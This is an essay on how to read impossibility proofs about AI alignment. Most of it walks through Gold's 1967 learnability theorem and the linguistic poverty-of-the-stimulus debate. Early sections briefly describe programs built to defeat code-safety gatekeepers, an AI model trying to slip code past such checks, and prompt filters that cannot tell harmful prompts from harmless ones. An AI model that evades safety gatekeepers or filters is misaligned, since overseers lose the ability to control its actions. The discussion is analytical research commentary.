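# What the poverty-of-the-stimulus debate teaches about trusting unlearnability proofs for AI

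## What an impossibility proof is, and where AI safety uses them

An impossibility proof is a mathematical argument that no method of a stated kind can do a stated task under stated conditions. In the 1930s, for example, Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Researchers now publish such proofs about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. If a paper proves that some part of alignment is impossible, a researcher working on that part has to decide whether to drop the problem, change it, or carry on as before.

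Papers disagree about what impossibility results mean for AI. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, concludes that alignment rests on "a fundamental logical contradiction". *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) goes further and rules out whole research programmes, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. By contrast, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis built on sixteen results, treats an impossibility result as "a design specification rather than a dead end". Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, listed more than forty results that bear on AI and found some too specific, or too reliant on unstated assumptions, to apply widely. Their table marks several entries as unproved, including Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim at it.

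Which advice fits a given proof depends on what exactly its author proved.

### The parts of a proof

Pérez-Acle (2026) gives a recent example in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. The setting is an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that decides, before each one runs, whether to allow it. A program is safe if it never performs a particular forbidden operation. Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper of a certain kind can approve every safe program and reject every unsafe one.

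To make that precise, he has to specify four things. The class of problems is every program in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on running time. The permitted methods are finite rulebooks in which each verdict comes with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. The information allowed includes the rule and the code, which the gatekeeper may read and run for as long as it likes. The standard of success is that the rulebook covers every safe program and nothing else.

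The proof uses a program that runs a given computation and then, if the computation finishes, performs the forbidden operation. This program is safe exactly when the computation never stops. A rulebook that certified every safe program and no unsafe one would therefore identify every computation that runs forever. We can already identify the computations that stop by running them until they do. With both methods, we could determine whether any given computation stops, which Turing proved no program can do.

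The conclusion changes if any one of these parts changes. If the rule covers only the first million steps, a gatekeeper can check it exactly, although Pérez-Acle also proves that any checker that is always right must use nearly that many steps on some program. If the gatekeeper may refuse some safe programs, it can admit only those of a simple, recognisable form, as does the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. According to Pérez-Acle, the main theorem applies to a real system only if the agent can submit arbitrary code with no fixed bound on running time, the rule concerns what the program does rather than how its text looks, and every verdict must come with evidence a machine can check.

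Proving that no algorithm can solve a problem requires an exact description of what counts as correct and which designs are allowed, whereas someone designing an algorithm can get by with a loose idea of the goal. Lynch (1989), who surveyed impossibility proofs about processes that must coordinate with one another in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, remarked that "it is not possible to fake an impossibility proof".

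Small changes to either description can matter a lot. In one of Lynch's examples, *n* processes take turns using a single resource and coordinate through one shared variable. If the rules limit how many times one process may overtake another that is waiting, the variable must be able to hold at least *n* + 1 different values. Lynch and her colleagues thought that about *n* values would also be necessary under the weaker rule that no process may wait forever. While trying to prove this, they found an algorithm that needs only about *n*/2.

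The order of "for every" and "there exists" is the part that readers most easily pass over. Compare two statements:

- For every gatekeeper, there exists a program that it fails to judge correctly.
- There exists a program that every gatekeeper fails to judge correctly.

Pérez-Acle's theorem is of the first form. The second statement is false because, for any one program, either the gatekeeper that approves everything or the gatekeeper that refuses everything is right about it. To show that the program a gatekeeper gets wrong depends on the gatekeeper, Pérez-Acle built a generator that takes a gatekeeper's code and writes a program to defeat it. That program runs the gatekeeper on its own code, then does the opposite of what the verdict implies. He tried the generator on eight gatekeepers under time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Seven were wrong every time about the programs written to defeat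 them, while the slowest, which ran each program for the full time limit, was always right.

A proof of the first form can hold even if a method succeeds on every problem anyone will actually meet. How reassuring that is depends on where the problems come from.

### Worst case and average case

Suppose you look for a name in an unsorted list of 100 names, reading from the top. In the worst case, the name is at the bottom and you make 100 comparisons. If the name is equally likely to be anywhere, you make 50.5 on average. You can work out the worst case without assuming anything about which lists turn up, but to work out the average you have to specify how likely each position is. In an impossibility proof with a worst-case standard, a method counts as failing if it fails on even one permitted input, however unusual.

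The two measures differ by a factor of two in that example, but they can differ by far more. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (Roughgarden, 2020) gives the simplex method as perhaps the most famous case. Simplex is a 1940s algorithm for linear programming, the task of maximizing or minimizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems on which its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, yet in practice it routinely solves problems with millions of variables. Someone who chose an algorithm by its worst case alone would switch to the ellipsoid method, which has a much better guarantee but is not competitive with simplex in practice.

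Worst-case analysis assumes what Roughgarden calls the "Murphy's Law" data model, in which an adversary who knows your algorithm picks its input. He thinks this is a rather paranoid way to look at most computing, but he makes an exception for security. Pérez-Acle also drew 2.2 million programs at random. About 1.6% were unsafe, and among the programs whose true status he could establish, running each for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one. The obstacle therefore hardly ever appears on random programs. But an AI assistant does not write programs at random, and Pérez-Acle says that other sources of programs would give other rates. An assistant that was trying to get something past the gatekeeper would be much more like Roughgarden's adversary than like a random source.

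As *Hardness Amplification of Optimization Problems* (2019) points out, a proof that a problem is hard in the worst case doesn't establish how hard a random instance is, and cryptography needs problems that are hard on typical instances as well as contrived ones. An average-case impossibility proof about AI would likewise be harder to dismiss than a worst-case one.

You can escape a worst-case result by assuming that inputs are well behaved, but according to *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026), the resulting algorithm works only where you know that the assumption holds.

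### Undecidable and hard problems

Three technical terms recur in the AI papers. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every input in finite time. The standard example is Turing's halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems where a machine can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. No algorithm can be both quick and correct on every input of an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quickly solvable. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but nobody has proved or disproved it.

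The coNP-complete problems are the hardest of the problems where a "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Is this system safe on every input?" is often a problem of this kind, because a single unsafe input proves that the answer is "no".

No algorithm can solve every instance of an undecidable problem, even with unlimited computing power, while an NP-hard or coNP-complete problem may only be slow to solve. These terms all describe the worst case, so a problem can belong to any of these categories even if most of the instances people care about are easy.

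### Value learning, verification and oversight

Impossibility proofs turn up in several parts of AI safety, and three of them will matter most here.

Value learning means inferring what people want from their behaviour, choices or statements, so that an AI can act on it. This is usually hard because the evidence fits more than one answer. A diner who always orders the cheapest dish may care about money or may not care about food. Brcic and Yampolskiy classify a theorem on the limits of deducing preferences under "indistinguishability", where different causes produce the same data and more data of the same kind cannot separate them.

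Verification means showing that a system has a stated property on every input it could receive. The hardness results above mostly concern verification. Yao argues that verifying the safety of a policy, the rule a system uses to choose its actions, is coNP-complete. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) relies on Rice's theorem of 1953, which extends Turing's result about whether a program stops to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. If an AI can run arbitrary programs, checking it for any such property is undecidable.

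Oversight means judging and correcting an AI's behaviour through tests, monitoring or structured argument. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof by Ball and colleagues about filters that screen prompts sent to a language model. The proof constructs models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It shows that such models are possible, but doesn't show that the models in use are like that.

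Großmann collects many impossibility results to support the claim that alignment "is not solvable". He concedes that the verification results are worst-case ones, and that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify. In his view, these results count against a general procedure for certifying alignment across open-ended conditions of use. That conclusion is much narrower than Yao's contradiction, and the theorems support it better.

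Some proofs offer the reader a choice instead of a verdict. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, consider an AI that advises a defender and an attacker who are in direct conflict. They prove that three conditions cannot all hold:

- The advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- In at least one conflict, the advice does not let the attacker work out his.
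- Both sides receive the same advice.

This is because, in the games Mattsson and colleagues study, an attacker who knows the defender's best strategy can easily calculate his own from it. But any two of the conditions can hold together if the attacker could not succeed without help. They suggest considering each condition in turn and asking which to give up. For example, a company that admits only vetted users gives up the third.

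Lynch had seen engineers do much the same in the 1980s. Most kept going after being told that their goal was impossible. She attributed this to flexibility in their goals rather than stubbornness, since they could often settle for a system that works with high enough probability. Because of the proof, they then had to state more precisely what their system did.

### Why language is a useful comparison

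Most impossibility proofs about alignment are only a few years old, so researchers have had little time to find out which of their conditions matter in practice. Linguistics, by contrast, has had an impossibility theorem about learning since 1967.

The theorem concerns formal languages, which are sets of strings. One such language contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, always with equal numbers of a's and b's. English, seen this way, is the set of all strings of words that are English sentences. A learner is a function from the data seen so far to a guess at the language. After ab and aabb, one learner might guess the language that contains just those two strings, another might guess the infinite language above, and both guesses would fit the data.

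The definition doesn't require a learner to be sensible. A function that ignores its data and always answers "English" is a learner, and it is always right if the language happens to be English. Since every language has a trivial learner like this, the useful question is whether a single learner can learn every language in some class, so the order of "for every" and "there exists" matters again. E. Mark Gold proved that for certain classes no learner can do this from example sentences alone.

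Linguists had reached a similar conclusion through an argument that Noam Chomsky named the poverty of the stimulus in 1980. Children hear a limited sample of sentences, some of them garbled, and are seldom told which strings of words are ungrammatical. Yet they come to agree on rules that the sample does not seem to settle. English speakers accept "What did you claim that Jack bought?" and reject "What did you make the claim that Jack bought?", although small children hear hardly any questions of either type. Chomsky and his followers concluded that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar, and many people took Gold's theorem as mathematical support. Critics replied that the sample is richer than it looks, or that what children are born with need not be specific to language.

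The debate over Gold's theorem is useful to someone weighing a proof about AI. The theorem is short and its proof is undisputed, so people have argued about what follows from it, and they have done so long enough to examine its conditions one at a time. We can also observe that children do learn the languages spoken around them. Any interpretation of the theorem that implies they cannot is therefore mistaken, and the remaining task is to find the condition that does not apply to them.

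A researcher with a proof about alignment has no such check, because there is no AI that everyone agrees is aligned and that the researcher could study to see how it avoided the theorem's conclusion. The linguists' experience therefore helps more with finding a proof's conditions than with predicting which of them will fail.

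## State the theorem exactly: what Gold proved in 1967

In Gold's model, a learner receives strings one at a time, forever, and after each one it guesses which language they come from. The language belongs to a class that the learner's designer knows in advance. Whether any learner can succeed depends on the class and on the kind of information it receives.

### Text, informants and success

Gold studied two main kinds of information. One, called a text, is an endless list of sentences of the language, in any order, that includes each sentence at least once. If the language's only sentences are *a* and *aa*, then the list *a*, *aa*, *a*, *aa* and so on is a text for it, and so is a list with a million copies of *a* before the first *aa*. A list that repeats *a* forever is a text for the smaller language {*a*}, but not for this one, because *aa* never appears.

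An informant labels every possible string as a sentence or a non-sentence. *Formal models of language learning* (Pinker, 1979) compares this to getting feedback from a native speaker on whether each string is acceptable. Unlike a text, an informant therefore supplies negative evidence, the information that some string is not a sentence of the language.

The learner succeeds if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it settles on the right language for good. Gold called this identification in the limit. The learner doesn't have to know that it has succeeded, and usually it can't, because a later string might still force it to change its guess.

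It has no deadline either. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, shows that a fixed deadline would leave very few classes identifiable. Suppose the language is either {*a*} or {*a*, *aa*} and the learner must be right by the hundredth sentence. If the first hundred sentences are all *a*, then whichever language the learner guesses, the list can continue in a way that makes the other one correct.

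A learner identifies a language if it succeeds on every text for that language, and it identifies a class if it identifies every language in the class. A class is identifiable from text if at least one learner identifies it.

### The theorem

Gold proved that no learner can identify a superfinite class of languages from text. A class is superfinite if it contains all the finite languages (those with finitely many sentences) and at least one infinite language. That is, for every learner, there is a language in the class and a text for that language on which the learner fails. The language and the text can be different for different learners.

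Johnson gives a more general form. Suppose a class contains an endless chain of languages, each of which has all the sentences of the one before and at least one more:

L₁ ⊂ L₂ ⊂ L₃ ⊂ …

If the class also contains L∞, the union of all the languages in the chain, then no learner can identify the class from text.

Gold's version follows from this one. Take an infinite language in a superfinite class and list its sentences in some order. Let L₁ contain the first sentence, L₂ the first two, and so on. Each of these languages is finite, so the class contains it, and their union is the original infinite language.

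Gold considered only learners that a computer could run, and his theorem holds even when a computer program must generate the text. Johnson's version covers every function from data to guesses, computable or not, but it allows any text, including those no program could generate.

### The proof, on strings of a's

Let Lₙ = {*a*, *aa*, …, *a*ⁿ}, where *a*ⁿ means *n* copies of *a* in a row. For example, L₃ has the three sentences *a*, *aa* and *aaa*. Let L∞ be the set of all strings of one or more *a*'s.

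Suppose some learner identifies every Lₙ. We can then construct a text for L∞ on which it fails.

1. Show the learner *a* again and again. If this went on forever it would be a text for L₁, so the learner must at some point guess L₁. Stop when it does.
2. Show it *aa* again and again. The whole list so far, continued with *aa* forever, would be a text for L₂, so the learner must at some point guess L₂. Stop when it does.
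3. Show it *aaa* until it guesses L₃, then *aaaa* until it guesses L₄, and carry on in this way without end.

The finished list contains every string of *a*'s, so it is a text for L∞. But the learner reading it guesses L₁, later L₂, later L₃, and so on, changing its guess infinitely often and never settling on L∞. So no learner can identify both the infinite language and all the finite languages in the chain.

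A learner is a fixed function, so its guesses on any list are already determined. The proof therefore only has to show that a bad list exists, and nobody has to watch the learner and react to it. The list must be able to repeat *a* until the learner guesses L₁, and the definition of a text allows this because it puts no limit on repetition.

### How particular learners fail

Scholz (2004), in *Gold's theorems and the logical problem of language acquisition*, describes two imaginary learners, Cautious Connie and Bold Bonnie. Connie never guesses an infinite language if a finite one fits the data. Suppose she always picks the smallest language in our chain that fits. If the target is L₅, she is right as soon as *aaaaa* appears, and she stays right. If the target is L∞, her guess is always too small, so she fails on every text, whatever its order.

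Bonnie is willing to guess an infinite language. Suppose she guesses L∞ once she has seen three different strings. She identifies L₁, L₂ and L∞. But if the target is L₃ or L₅₀, she guesses L∞ and never changes her guess, because every sentence she sees is also in L∞. Pinker quotes Gold's explanation that a learner can never find out from a text that its guess is too large.

According to Scholz, Gold showed that every strategy has either Connie's problem or Bonnie's. She was replying to the psychologist Brian MacWhinney, who had proposed that children avoid the difficulty by learning conservatively, a strategy that has Connie's problem.

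A subtler learner might treat the absence of longer strings as a clue. Johnson mentions a rule like this, in which the learner switches to a smaller language if nothing outside it turns up within 1,000 sentences. In our example, the learner could guess L∞ if the longest string so far first appeared within the last 1,000 sentences, and otherwise guess the smallest language that fits. It identifies every Lₙ, because the longest string in Lₙ eventually appears and nothing longer follows. It also does well on many texts for L∞. If the strings arrive as *a*, *aa*, *aaa* and so on without repeats, it is right from the start.

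If the text now repeats each string 2,000 times before moving to the next, the learner guesses L∞, then L₁, then L∞ again, then L₂, and never stops switching. If we change 1,000 to a million, a text with more repetitions will still defeat the learner. The theorem guarantees that such a text exists but doesn't establish how often a learner would encounter one.

The difficulty arises because the class contains both the whole chain and its union. If we remove L∞, Connie identifies every remaining language. If we keep L∞ but end the chain at L₅₀, a learner can identify all 51 languages by guessing the smallest language that fits until it sees a string longer than fifty *a*'s, and then guessing L∞. In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition for a class to be identifiable.

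### What text and informants permit

Gold worked out which standard classes of formal languages are identifiable from each kind of information. Each class in the table contains the ones above it. The last column covers a special kind of text, explained below.

| Class | Languages in it | From any text | From an informant | From rule-generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Those with finitely many sentences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
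| Regular | Those that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, such as all strings of *a*'s | No | Yes | Yes |
| Context-free | Also includes *ab*, *aabb*, *aaabbb* and so on | No | Yes | Yes |
| Context-sensitive | Also includes *abc*, *aabbcc*, *aaabbbccc* and so on | No | Yes | Yes |
| Primitive recursive | Those with a membership test in which every loop has a limit set before it starts | No | Yes | Yes |
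| Recursive | Those with any membership test that always gives an answer | No | No | Yes |
| Recursively enumerable | Those whose sentences a program can list | No | No | Yes |

The first column of answers follows from the theorem because the regular languages include every finite language and also L∞. They therefore form a superfinite class, as does every class below them in the table. Pinker, following the linguists of his time, places human languages within the context-sensitive class. Learning from text therefore fails well before the classes are rich enough to include English.

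With an informant, the languages made of strings of *a*'s are easy to learn. The learner guesses L∞ until the informant labels some string a non-sentence. If the shortest string rejected so far is *aaaaaa*, the learner guesses L₅. When the target is finite, the informant must eventually reject the string that is one *a* too long, and from then on the learner is right.

For larger classes, Gold used identification by enumeration. The learner has a list of all the grammars in the class. It guesses the first one that agrees with all the data so far and moves down the list whenever a new string conflicts with its guess. The informant eventually provides data that rules out each wrong grammar, so the learner reaches a correct one after finitely many steps and keeps it.

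This method needs a complete list of grammars and a way to test whether each one generates a given string. Both are available for the primitive recursive languages but not for the recursive languages, because no program can list membership tests for all the recursive languages without also listing some programs that run forever on some strings.

A "yes" in the table does not mean that learning is practical. Pinker calculates that a learner enumerating the regular grammars with seven symbols and seven internal states would have more than 10¹⁰⁰ candidates to test. Gold proved that no other method can be faster than enumeration on some languages without being slower on others. If another method finds a language sooner, the enumerating learner must at that moment be guessing a different language that also fits the data. Had that language been the target, the enumerating learner would have found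 it first.

The last column contains what Johnson calls an anomaly. Even the recursively enumerable languages, the largest class in the table, are identifiable from text if a primitive recursive rule determines which sentence appears at each step and the learner may answer with a program that lists the sentences of the language. The learner can identify the rule that produces the text instead of working on the language directly. For example, if the strings of *a*'s cycle through lengths one to five, the learner searches a list of possible rules until it finds one that fits, and that rule also lists the language.

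Both conditions are necessary. Superfinite classes are again impossible to identify if the text may come from any computable rule, or if the learner must answer with a test for membership rather than a program that lists sentences. Pinker finds it hard to believe that the time elapsed since learning began determines every sentence a child hears, and Johnson sees no interesting psychological interpretation of the result. The result does show that learnability can depend heavily on a detail of the model that most summaries of the theorem leave out.

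### What the theorem does not say

Johnson wrote his paper because linguists, philosophers and psychologists kept misreporting the theorem. The mistakes he corrects are easy to see in the example that uses strings of *a*'s.

Learnability in Gold's sense is a property of classes of languages. His theorem doesn't show that any single language is unlearnable, since any one language, whether L∞ or English, has a trivial learner that always guesses it. Levelt's *What Became of LAD?* (1975), an early account of Gold's work for psycholinguists, nevertheless defines learnability for individual languages and reports that only finite ones are learnable from text. Jeffrey Elman and colleagues likewise wrote in 1996 that relative clauses might make a language unlearnable in Gold's sense.

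The theorem also doesn't depend on how complicated the languages are. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon took it to be about the layered structure of human grammar, but the languages in our chain have no structure beyond length. Having infinitely many languages doesn't by itself make a class unlearnable either. In one learnable class, the first language contains every string with one *b* followed by some *a*'s, the second every string with two *b*'s followed by some *a*'s, and so on. There are infinitely many of these languages, all infinite, but a learner can identify any of them from a single sentence because no two share a sentence. In the chain, every sentence of a smaller language is also in all the larger ones.

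Gold's impossibility theorem covers every learner, including those with biases, clever strategies or poor memories. The third mistake is to think that it concerns only an unusually naive one. Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff described Gold's learner as unbiased, and Fiona Cowie wrote that Gold-style learners test every logically possible grammar. Johnson suspects that they had in mind the enumerating learner, which Gold used to prove a different result, that some classes are identifiable. Even the enumerating learner doesn't test every grammar, because in an infinite class a learner that did so would never settle on one.

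No bias lets a learner identify every language in the class, but a bias can change which ones it gets right. Bonnie readily generalizes, so she learns L∞ but fails on L₃ and every Lₙ after it. A preference for simple grammars has a similar effect. Pinker, citing Gold, notes that some fairly simple grammar generates every possible string over a given vocabulary. That grammar fits any text, so a learner that always picks the simplest grammar that fits will never arrive at a more complex one. In our example, the grammar for all strings of *a*'s is very short, and the learner would choose it over the grammar for any Lₙ that takes longer to describe.

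### The ways out that Gold suggested

Gold saw that his result conflicted with what people believed about children. They learn languages well above the finite class, and they seem to do so without an informant. He argued that anyone who accepts identification in the limit as a model of learning must accept at least one of three conclusions:

- The class of possible human languages is much smaller than the standard models of syntax suggest. Even if English is context-sensitive, most context-sensitive languages may be ones that no human community could speak.
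- Children receive negative evidence in some form that researchers have not recognised.
- Only some texts can occur. There might be a restriction on the order of sentences, for example, and a child might then learn that a string is unacceptable from its absence in a certain context.

Each conclusion changes one part of the model. The first shrinks the class of languages until it no longer contains a chain together with its union. The second moves the child towards the informant column of the table. The third, like the restriction to rule-generated texts, removes some of the texts on which a learner could fail. It also lets the learner use indirect negative evidence, which means inferring that a form is disallowed because it hasn't appeared. This evidence is of no use when every text is possible. But if every text for L∞ had to introduce a longer string at least once in every 1,000 sentences,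 the learner with the 1,000-sentence rule would identify the whole chain and its union.

The theorem gives no reason to prefer one of these conclusions to another. Many readers drew the first and added that the restriction on possible languages must be innate. As Johnson points out, nothing in Gold's model represents innateness, so that claim does not follow from the theorem. Clark and Lappin (2011) likewise deny that Gold's results entail linguistic nativism, the view that children are born with knowledge specific to language.

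All three conclusions also keep Gold's standard of success, which is the part of the model Johnson objects to most.

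## Find the premises that connect the theorem to children

Gold's theorem is about functions and sets of strings. It implies nothing about children without premises about what they hear, what they learn and what counts as success. Linguists have two arguments that children start with some knowledge of grammar. Neither needs a theorem, but both have become mixed up with Gold's.

### Chomsky's argument from missing evidence

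English speakers turn "The dog in the corner is hungry" into a question by moving "is" to the front: "Is the dog in the corner hungry?" A child who hears many pairs like this could arrive at either of two rules:

- The first-auxiliary rule: move the first auxiliary verb (a verb such as "is" or "can") to the front.
- The main-clause rule: move the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front.

The rules produce the same question whenever the sentence has only one auxiliary. They produce different questions from "The dog that is in the corner is hungry", where the first "is" belongs to the relative clause. The main-clause rule correctly gives "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?" The first-auxiliary rule gives "Is the dog that in the corner is hungry?", which English speakers reject.

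Chomsky claimed that a person might go through much or all of life without hearing a sentence that separates the two rules. If children learn the main-clause rule anyway, he argued, something other than experience must lead them to it. In *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, Pullum and Scholz (2002) accept that children learn this rule, citing experiments by Crain and Nakayama. They also accept that children would need the separating sentences to learn it from experience, but they dispute that those sentences are so rare. In *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, Legate and Yang (2002) reply that the evidence exists but is insufficient.

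Pullum and Scholz point out that the claim of rarity also creates a problem for Chomsky's argument. If people almost never say such sentences, someone who had learned the first-auxiliary rule could go unnoticed. Everyday conversation therefore can't show that every child learns the right rule, so the argument needs experiments like Crain and Nakayama's.

Laurence and Margolis (2001), in *The Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, defend a general version of the argument that doesn't use Gold's theorem. They argue that indefinitely many sets of rules fit what children hear. The correct rules are often not the simplest or most natural of these, and the data that would single them out are often unavailable. A child with no innate knowledge or biases specific to language therefore couldn't reliably find the correct grammar. Children do find it, so they must have some such knowledge or biases.

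### The logical problem of language acquisition

Suppose a child learning English guesses a language that contains every English sentence plus strings like "Kicked Mary the boy". No English sentence she hears will conflict with her guess. If nobody tells her that the extra strings are wrong, it seems she should keep them. Yet children end up with English. The logical problem of language acquisition is how they manage this. In *Clarifying the logical problem of language acquisition*, Pinker describes it as the question of how acquisition could work in principle.

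In Chomsky's example, a linguist could find the decisive sentences by searching, but children supposedly don't hear them. In the logical problem, every English sentence fits both languages, so none could be decisive. Pullum and Scholz call the first difficulty stimulus poverty and the second stimulus absence.

Auxiliary fronting involves both. Robert Freidin observed that "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?" is compatible with a looser rule that lets speakers front any auxiliary. A child who hears that sentence can drop the first-auxiliary rule, but she has no reason to drop the looser one.

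Johnson argues that the logical problem is distinct from Gold's theorem, though the two are easy to confuse because a child who has guessed too large a language is in the same position as Bold Bonnie. A child could escape the logical problem by noticing that nobody says things like "Kicked Mary the boy" and changing her guess. But Gold's theorem still applies to learners who use this indirect negative evidence, as the learner with the 1,000-sentence rule showed.

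### How Gold's theorem joined the argument

Pinker wrote his 1979 review partly because psychologists who studied children's language seldom cited the mathematical work. He set six conditions for a theory of language learning. The theory must first explain how children can learn a language at all. It must also explain how they do so in roughly three years and with the kinds of information they get.

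To apply Gold's theorem, Pinker needed the premise that children learn from a text. He relied on studies including one from 1970, in which Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon found that parents responded no differently to their children's grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. He concluded that the child "seems to be in a text situation", where Gold's learner must fail.

Since children do learn language, he reasoned that some feature of Gold's model must be what rules learning out, perhaps the standard of success or the information available. But he still used the theorem against what he called the extreme empiricist proposal, that people have no language-specific constraints on the rules they can learn. He argued that Gold's enumerating learner is the most powerful general learner imaginable, and that even it fails on a text. It can learn under a weaker standard of success, but not within a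 human lifetime.

The point about lifetimes is weaker than it looks. No method learns every language faster than enumeration does, but a child needs to be fast only on human languages and can be extremely slow on the rest.

Kenneth Wexler, Henry Hamburger and Peter Culicover asked which innate constraints would be enough. They worked with transformational grammars, in which base rules build an underlying structure for each sentence and other rules, called transformations, rearrange it into the form people say. In 1973 Wexler and Hamburger assumed that all languages share the same base rules and that the learner knows them from the start and has to learn only the transformations. They proved that the learner still cannot identify the language from sentences alone. Pinker took this as evidence against an extreme form of nativism also, although he allowed that a different innate constraint might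 succeed.

In their later work, the learner receives each sentence together with its meaning. The three also restricted the transformations. Under their Binary Principle, for example, a transformation may refer to at most two adjacent levels of nested clauses. Without some such limit, a learner with a wrong rule might have to wait for an arbitrarily complex sentence to expose the mistake. With this principle and one other, they proved that the probability that the learner has a correct grammar approaches 1 as it sees more data, and that sentences with at most two levels of embedded clauses are enough. Chomsky had independently proposed the same limit to describe English, which suggested that it was more than a convenience for the proof.

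Wexler and Culicover published a book on this work in 1980, which the linguist Baker described in a review as an interim report on a long-term project. Pinker thought the project had shown that learnability implies strong innate constraints. The proof supports only the weaker claim that constraints of this kind are enough for this learner when it also has access to meanings, not that every successful learner needs them. Even so, in a 1999 passage that Clark and Lappin quote, Wexler ranked learnability theory and the poverty of the stimulus as the strongest arguments for innateness.

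### The argument in five steps

Johnson reconstructs the argument that people have built on Gold's theorem roughly as follows:

1. If nothing constrains which languages a child can guess, then either children get negative evidence or natural languages are unlearnable.
2. Any such constraints must be innate.
3. Children do not get negative evidence.
4. Natural languages are learnable.
5. Therefore, there are innate constraints on language acquisition.

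The theorem supports only the first premise. If a child may guess any language, her possible guesses include an endless chain of languages and its union, so the theorem applies. Cowie replied that a general-purpose preference, such as one for more general hypotheses, would be enough to make natural languages learnable. But the theorem also covers biased learners, so such a preference could help only if the set of human languages doesn't contain such a chain, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply to them anyway.

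Defenders of the premise that the constraints are innate give a different kind of argument. They reason that children need the constraints very early, and that the constraints look too complicated for a small child to have learned.

Critics have more often attacked the premise that children get no negative evidence. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that children predict what adults will say next and treat a failed prediction as evidence against the rule behind it, which would give them plenty of negative evidence without anyone correcting them. Johnson answers that Gold's theorem also covers learners who do this, so failed predictions are not the kind of negative evidence that the argument's opening premise is about. He is right about a learner who must cope with every possible text. But failed predictions may still help an actual child, depending on how adults talk, which the theorem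 does not restrict.

That leaves the premise that natural languages are learnable. It seems undeniable, since children learn them, but Johnson's main objection concerns what "learnable" means.

### Identifiable and acquirable

Johnson calls a class of languages identifiable if it meets Gold's standard. He calls it acquirable if normal children pick up its languages in normal conditions. He offers acquirability as a rough description of what psychologists mean by learning a language, not as a precise theory. The two standards differ in four ways:

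| | Identifiable | Acquirable |
|---|---|---|
| Who must succeed | At least one function from data to guesses | Almost every normal child |
| On what data | Every text, however odd or repetitive | Almost every normal environment |
| With what result | Exactly the target language | The target language or one similar enough |
| By when | After some finite time, which can differ for each text | Between the ages of one and five |

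To identify a language, a learner must eventually reach a point in every text after which its guess is right, but how long that takes can vary from text to text with no upper limit. Children acquiring a language must succeed by a single deadline that holds across all normal environments. Johnson cites an estimate by J. L. Morgan that a child acquires her language after encountering about 4,280,000 sentences, or roughly 2,900 a day if spread evenly over four years.

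By contrast, a learner can identify the language {*a*, *aa*} from a text that repeats *a* five million times before *aa* first appears. Morgan's child needs fewer sentences than that to learn all of English.

Neither standard implies the other. The class of all finite languages is identifiable, because Cautious Connie only has to wait until she has seen every sentence. But one of these languages consists of ten billion strings with no pattern. A child who heard 4.28 million sentences would encounter fewer than one in a thousand of these strings and have no way to work out the rest.

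A class can also be acquirable without being identifiable. In the chain from Gold's proof, Lₙ contains the strings of up to *n* *a*'s, and L∞ contains the strings of any number of *a*'s. Suppose parents who speak Lₙ always begin by saying its longest sentence twice, while parents who speak L∞ never begin with a repeated sentence. Children who relied on this habit would know their language after two sentences. The class would still be unidentifiable, because Gold's standard requires learners to succeed even on texts that don't follow the habit.

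The five-step argument seems to work only if "learnable" changes its meaning partway through. If it means acquirable, natural languages are clearly learnable, but nobody has shown that unconstrained children without negative evidence would fail to acquire them. If it means identifiable, the theorem shows that unconstrained learners would fail, but we don't know that natural languages are learnable, because children's success in ordinary homes doesn't rule out some bizarre text on which every learner would fail. Someone assessing a proof about AI can likewise check whether words like "safe" and "verifiable" mean the same thing in the theorem as in the premises that connect it to real systems.

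Johnson compares Gold's theorem with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic. This doesn't matter in practice, because the truths that calculators can't compute are far from anything people ask them to work out. Likewise, he says, Gold's theorem may restrict children only in cases that never arise in a normal environment.

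The comparison shows how a correct impossibility proof can be harmless, but we understand calculators better than we understand children. We know what people type into a calculator and why it gets the answer right. We know that children learn language in normal environments, but the theorem doesn't establish whether they do so because ordinary speech is unusually helpful or because human languages form a class that is easy to learn.

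### Objections to the model itself

People on both sides of the debate have misjudged the theorem. Deacon, Elman and Cowie all misreported what Gold proved while criticising nativism or arguments for it. Other objections, including one from Chomsky, concern whether Gold's model could describe children at all.

Chomsky was commenting on work by Daniel Osherson, Michael Stob and Scott Weinstein, who had extended Gold's model. He warned that they were studying languages as public sets of sentences, whereas he was interested in the state of mind that lets a person speak a language. He also objected that they ignored the structure of sentences. Johnson illustrates this with two grammars that both generate *aa*, *aaaa* and so on. One repeatedly adds *aa* to the end of a string, so it groups *aaaa* as [[aa]aa]. The other repeatedly adds an *a* to each end, so it groups *aaaa* as [a[aa]a].

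Johnson replies that a guess in Gold's model can represent a state of the learner's brain, so the model doesn't have to be about public languages. Finding both the right strings and their structure is harder than finding the strings alone, so if a learner can't find the strings, it can't find both.

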